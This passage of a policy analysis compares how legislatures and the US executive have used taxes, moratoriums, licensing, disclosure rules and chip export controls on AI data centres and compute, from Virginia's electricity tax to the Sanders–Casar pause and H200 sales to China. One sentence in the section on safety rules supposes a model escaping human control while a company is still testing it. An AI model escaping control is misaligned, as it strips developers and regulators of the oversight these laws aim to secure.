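Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres in the world, and in 2026 it became the first state to tax their electricity. Nearly two decades earlier, it had exempted their equipment from sales tax, and by 2026 the exemption was expected to cost the state $1.6 billion a year. The Associated Press's *Virginia has a data center boon* reports that the state Senate voted to end the exemption early, which would have restored a sales tax of at least 5.3% on the equipment.

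The dispute divided the state's Democrats and held up the budget. Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026) describes the positions in mid-June, two weeks before the deadline. The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption, add no new charges and study the industry's effects. Governor Abigail Spanberger supported the House, arguing that ending the exemption would break a promise to the companies.

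The Senate then offered to keep the exemption in return for a yearly fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on data centres' diesel generators, depending on their capacity and emissions. It expected the fee to raise $1.2 billion in its first full year. Louise Lucas, who chaired the Senate's finance committee, still preferred to end the exemption but said that the fee would make data centres "pay their fair share". A construction union opposed the fee too, to protect its members' jobs.

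In late June, Virginia's two houses agreed to tax data centres' electricity at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, including power they generate themselves. The tax lasts two years and can raise no more than $600 million a year. Data centres keep their sales-tax exemption until 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the deal "essentially what industry lobbyists asked for".

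The industry will pay at most $1.2 billion over the two years and keeps an exemption that costs the state about three times as much as the tax can raise in a year. A company that buys $1 billion of servers saves at least $53 million in sales tax. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year pays $9.6 million in electricity tax, so it would take more than five years for that tax to equal the saving.

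The $600 million ceiling also makes the tax less effective at reducing electricity use. Data centres together reach the ceiling once they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 6.2 gigawatts. Using more electricity than that adds nothing to the industry's total tax bill. The tax then works more like a fixed contribution to the budget than a Pigouvian charge for the harm data centres do to their neighbours, which is how TaxProf Blog treats it.

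The Virginia case is the best evidence that a legislature can agree on a charge for data centres, but it is weak evidence that legislators prefer charges to limits. Legislators were choosing between a large charge, a small one and none, and neither house proposed a limit on construction or compute. Keohane and colleagues' account of lobbying suggests that firms will oppose taxes, but in Virginia a small temporary tax protected companies from losing a much larger tax break.

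Other states have had the same dispute over exemptions. In 2024 Georgia's legislature voted to suspend the state's sales-tax exemption for new data centres, but Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill.

### From licensing proposals to a pause

Proposals to license AI developers reached Congress before most of the tax proposals. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. To keep a licence, developers would have to test their models, manage risks and report incidents. The framework set no compute threshold and did not limit the number of licences.

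Legislators soon began using compute to define who their bills covered. One US Senate bill from the 2023–24 session defined a covered data centre by a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, equal to about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal returned with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing programme before deploying them. According to Congress Docket, changing the definition would require a rule from the energy secretary and the approval of Congress. This process is a slow way to keep up with better algorithms. The bill would also require officials to prepare options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

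The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has a lower and more flexible threshold. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Developers could not train, modify or fine-tune covered systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.

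The pause has no fixed end, so a president who disliked it could shorten it by quickly issuing weak rules, and one who liked it could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty. The ban on modifying covered systems could also stop a developer from fixing a dangerous fault in a model already in use, unless the bill's detailed rules allow repairs.

After the pause, the bill would create a licensing system with no quota. Developers would need government authorisation to develop covered models and approval to deploy them, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide).

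*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence based on what a system can do, with no compute threshold. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That is a lower bar than exceeding humans at everything, and a strict regulator might argue that some existing models already meet it. Reckless violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, which remained in committee in November (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

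### Moratoriums on data centres

In March 2026 Sanders introduced a different kind of limit in the US Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres. A site would be covered if it developed or ran AI models at scale, or if it could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office announced a House version in June.

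The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products, shared AI's wealth with the public and protected workers from displacement. New data centres would also have to create union jobs, receive no subsidies, avoid raising household electricity bills or harming the environment, and win the consent of nearby communities. The moratorium would serve partly as leverage for other policies, possibly including a tax. The bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws. The United States doesn't have such laws, so at first the ban would probably apply to almost every country.

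This bill comes closer than the Sanders–Casar pause to a fixed quota on all compute, because existing data centres could keep operating but nobody could add to them. Their owners would in effect hold free licences based on past construction. Rents for chips would probably rise, and the large cloud companies would benefit until Congress shared out the gains. The moratorium would limit compute more firmly if officials counted replacing old chips with faster ones as an upgrade. If it froze only buildings, compute could still grow, because newer chips do more with each megawatt.

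A limit on the size of data centres would not necessarily prevent frontier training. A 20-megawatt site can run about 14,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their maximum speed, these chips could reach the Sanders–Casar threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three weeks.

Maine came closest to a statewide moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill to block data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027 while a state council studied their effects. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, supported a moratorium in principle but vetoed the bill because it did not exempt a planned data centre at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The legislature failed to override the veto.

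Mills's reason for the veto concerned a particular project, as did the local votes in Harwood and Clarksville. A majority of legislators supported the bill, but fewer than the two-thirds needed to override the veto, so the bill's failure in Maine does not show that a limit is unpopular with legislators.

No country has adopted an international cap on compute. One of the strictest published proposals is a 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, because people could otherwise divide a prohibited run among many small sites. The Sanders–Casar bill would commit the United States to seeking an agreement against superintelligence,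 but wouldn't commit other countries to any particular cap.

### Safety rules without a limit or a price

Legislatures have been more willing to use compute thresholds to decide which developers must disclose information. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about their models and report serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York passed a similar law the same year. Neither law limits how much compute a developer may use or charges for it.

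The FRONTIER Act in Congress takes a similar approach, with audits and disclosure requirements for frontier developers. A Senate draft from John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would go further. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would have a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

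Under a licence, a developer must wait for permission, so delays and understaffing among officials hold up release. The Senate draft would instead give officials the power to block a model, which could apparently go out unless they intervened, so the same delays would help the developer. The power to block release would also do nothing about dangers that arise earlier, such as a model that escapes human control while a company is still testing it.

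### Export licences for AI chips

The US executive branch already licenses compute exports, but not domestic use. Since October 2022, American companies have needed licences from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China. Officials judge a chip mainly by its processing speed, adjusted for the precision of its calculations. Congress gave the executive this power in a 2018 export control law and does not vote on individual rules.

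In January 2025 the Biden administration turned the system into something close to a licence quota. Its "AI diffusion" rule divided countries into groups and limited most of those outside a circle of close allies to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, though trusted companies could obtain more. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before companies had to comply.

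The administration then began to charge for sales it had previously blocked. In return for export licences, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the government 15% of their revenue from selling certain chips to China. The arrangement raised legal problems because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and the 2018 law prohibits fees for export licences. Later that month, Nvidia said the government had not put the arrangement into a regulation.

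In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The administration implemented this in January 2026 through two measures. One allowed officials to approve H200 sales case by case, as long as the total computing power of the chips sent to China stayed below half of what American customers bought. The other put a 25% tariff on such chips when they entered the United States. The chips are made in Taiwan and had to pass through the United States for testing on the way to China, so the tariff worked much like an export tax.

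A charge and a quantity limit replaced a near-ban on selling the H200 to China, though Nvidia's most advanced chips could still not be sold there. The limit was loose because it rose with American sales. Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as American customers did. The US government's share of the sales also gave it a financial reason to approve them.

### Which instrument for which harm

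The table sets out the main measures by instrument. It leaves out plans that mainly remove tax breaks or transfer shares.

| Measure | What it counts | Limit or rate | Main concern | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden's excise (Congress) | Data-centre revenue | Undecided, higher for hyperscalers | Local costs, job losses | Draft |
| Salinas's tax (Congress) | Electricity | 1 cent per kWh | Local costs | Introduced |
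| Casar's token tax (Congress) | Tokens | Linked to unemployment | Job losses | Introduced |
| Virginia's tax (state) | Electricity | 1.1 cents per kWh, up to $600 million a year | Local costs | Enacted |
| Town and city bans (local) | Data-centre construction | Zero, or a size limit | Local costs | Many enacted |
| Maine's moratorium (state) | Data centres of 20 MW or more | Zero until November 2027 | Local costs | Vetoed |
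| Data Center Moratorium Act (Congress) | Data-centre construction | Zero until new laws pass | Local costs, job losses, catastrophe | In committee |
| Sanders–Casar bill (Congress) | Training compute | Zero above 10²⁵, then licences | Catastrophe | In committee |
| H200 exports to China (executive) | Chips and their speed | Half of US sales, plus a 25% tariff | Military and technological rivalry | Adopted January 2026 |

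Legislators concerned about job losses have mostly proposed taxes, because displaced workers need money and a limit on compute raises none. For catastrophic risk, they have proposed pauses, licences and safety rules. The tax best suited to that risk would have a rate that rises with the size of a training run, but none of the federal tax bills described here has one. Governments have used both taxes and limits to address local harms, and the choice seems to depend on which level of government decides. Towns can refuse a data centre but usually can't design a new tax, while a state with a budget to balance has more use for the revenue.

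The choice of instrument also depends on what a government stands to lose. Virginia, which has more than 600 data centres, taxed them lightly and kept their exemption, while Maine, which has hardly any large ones, came close to imposing an 18-month ban. Both decisions are consistent with the voting model, in which people who do little of an activity favour strict limits on it. But Maine's governor stopped the ban to protect one project, and two states are too few to separate the effect of the industry's size from that of each state's politics.
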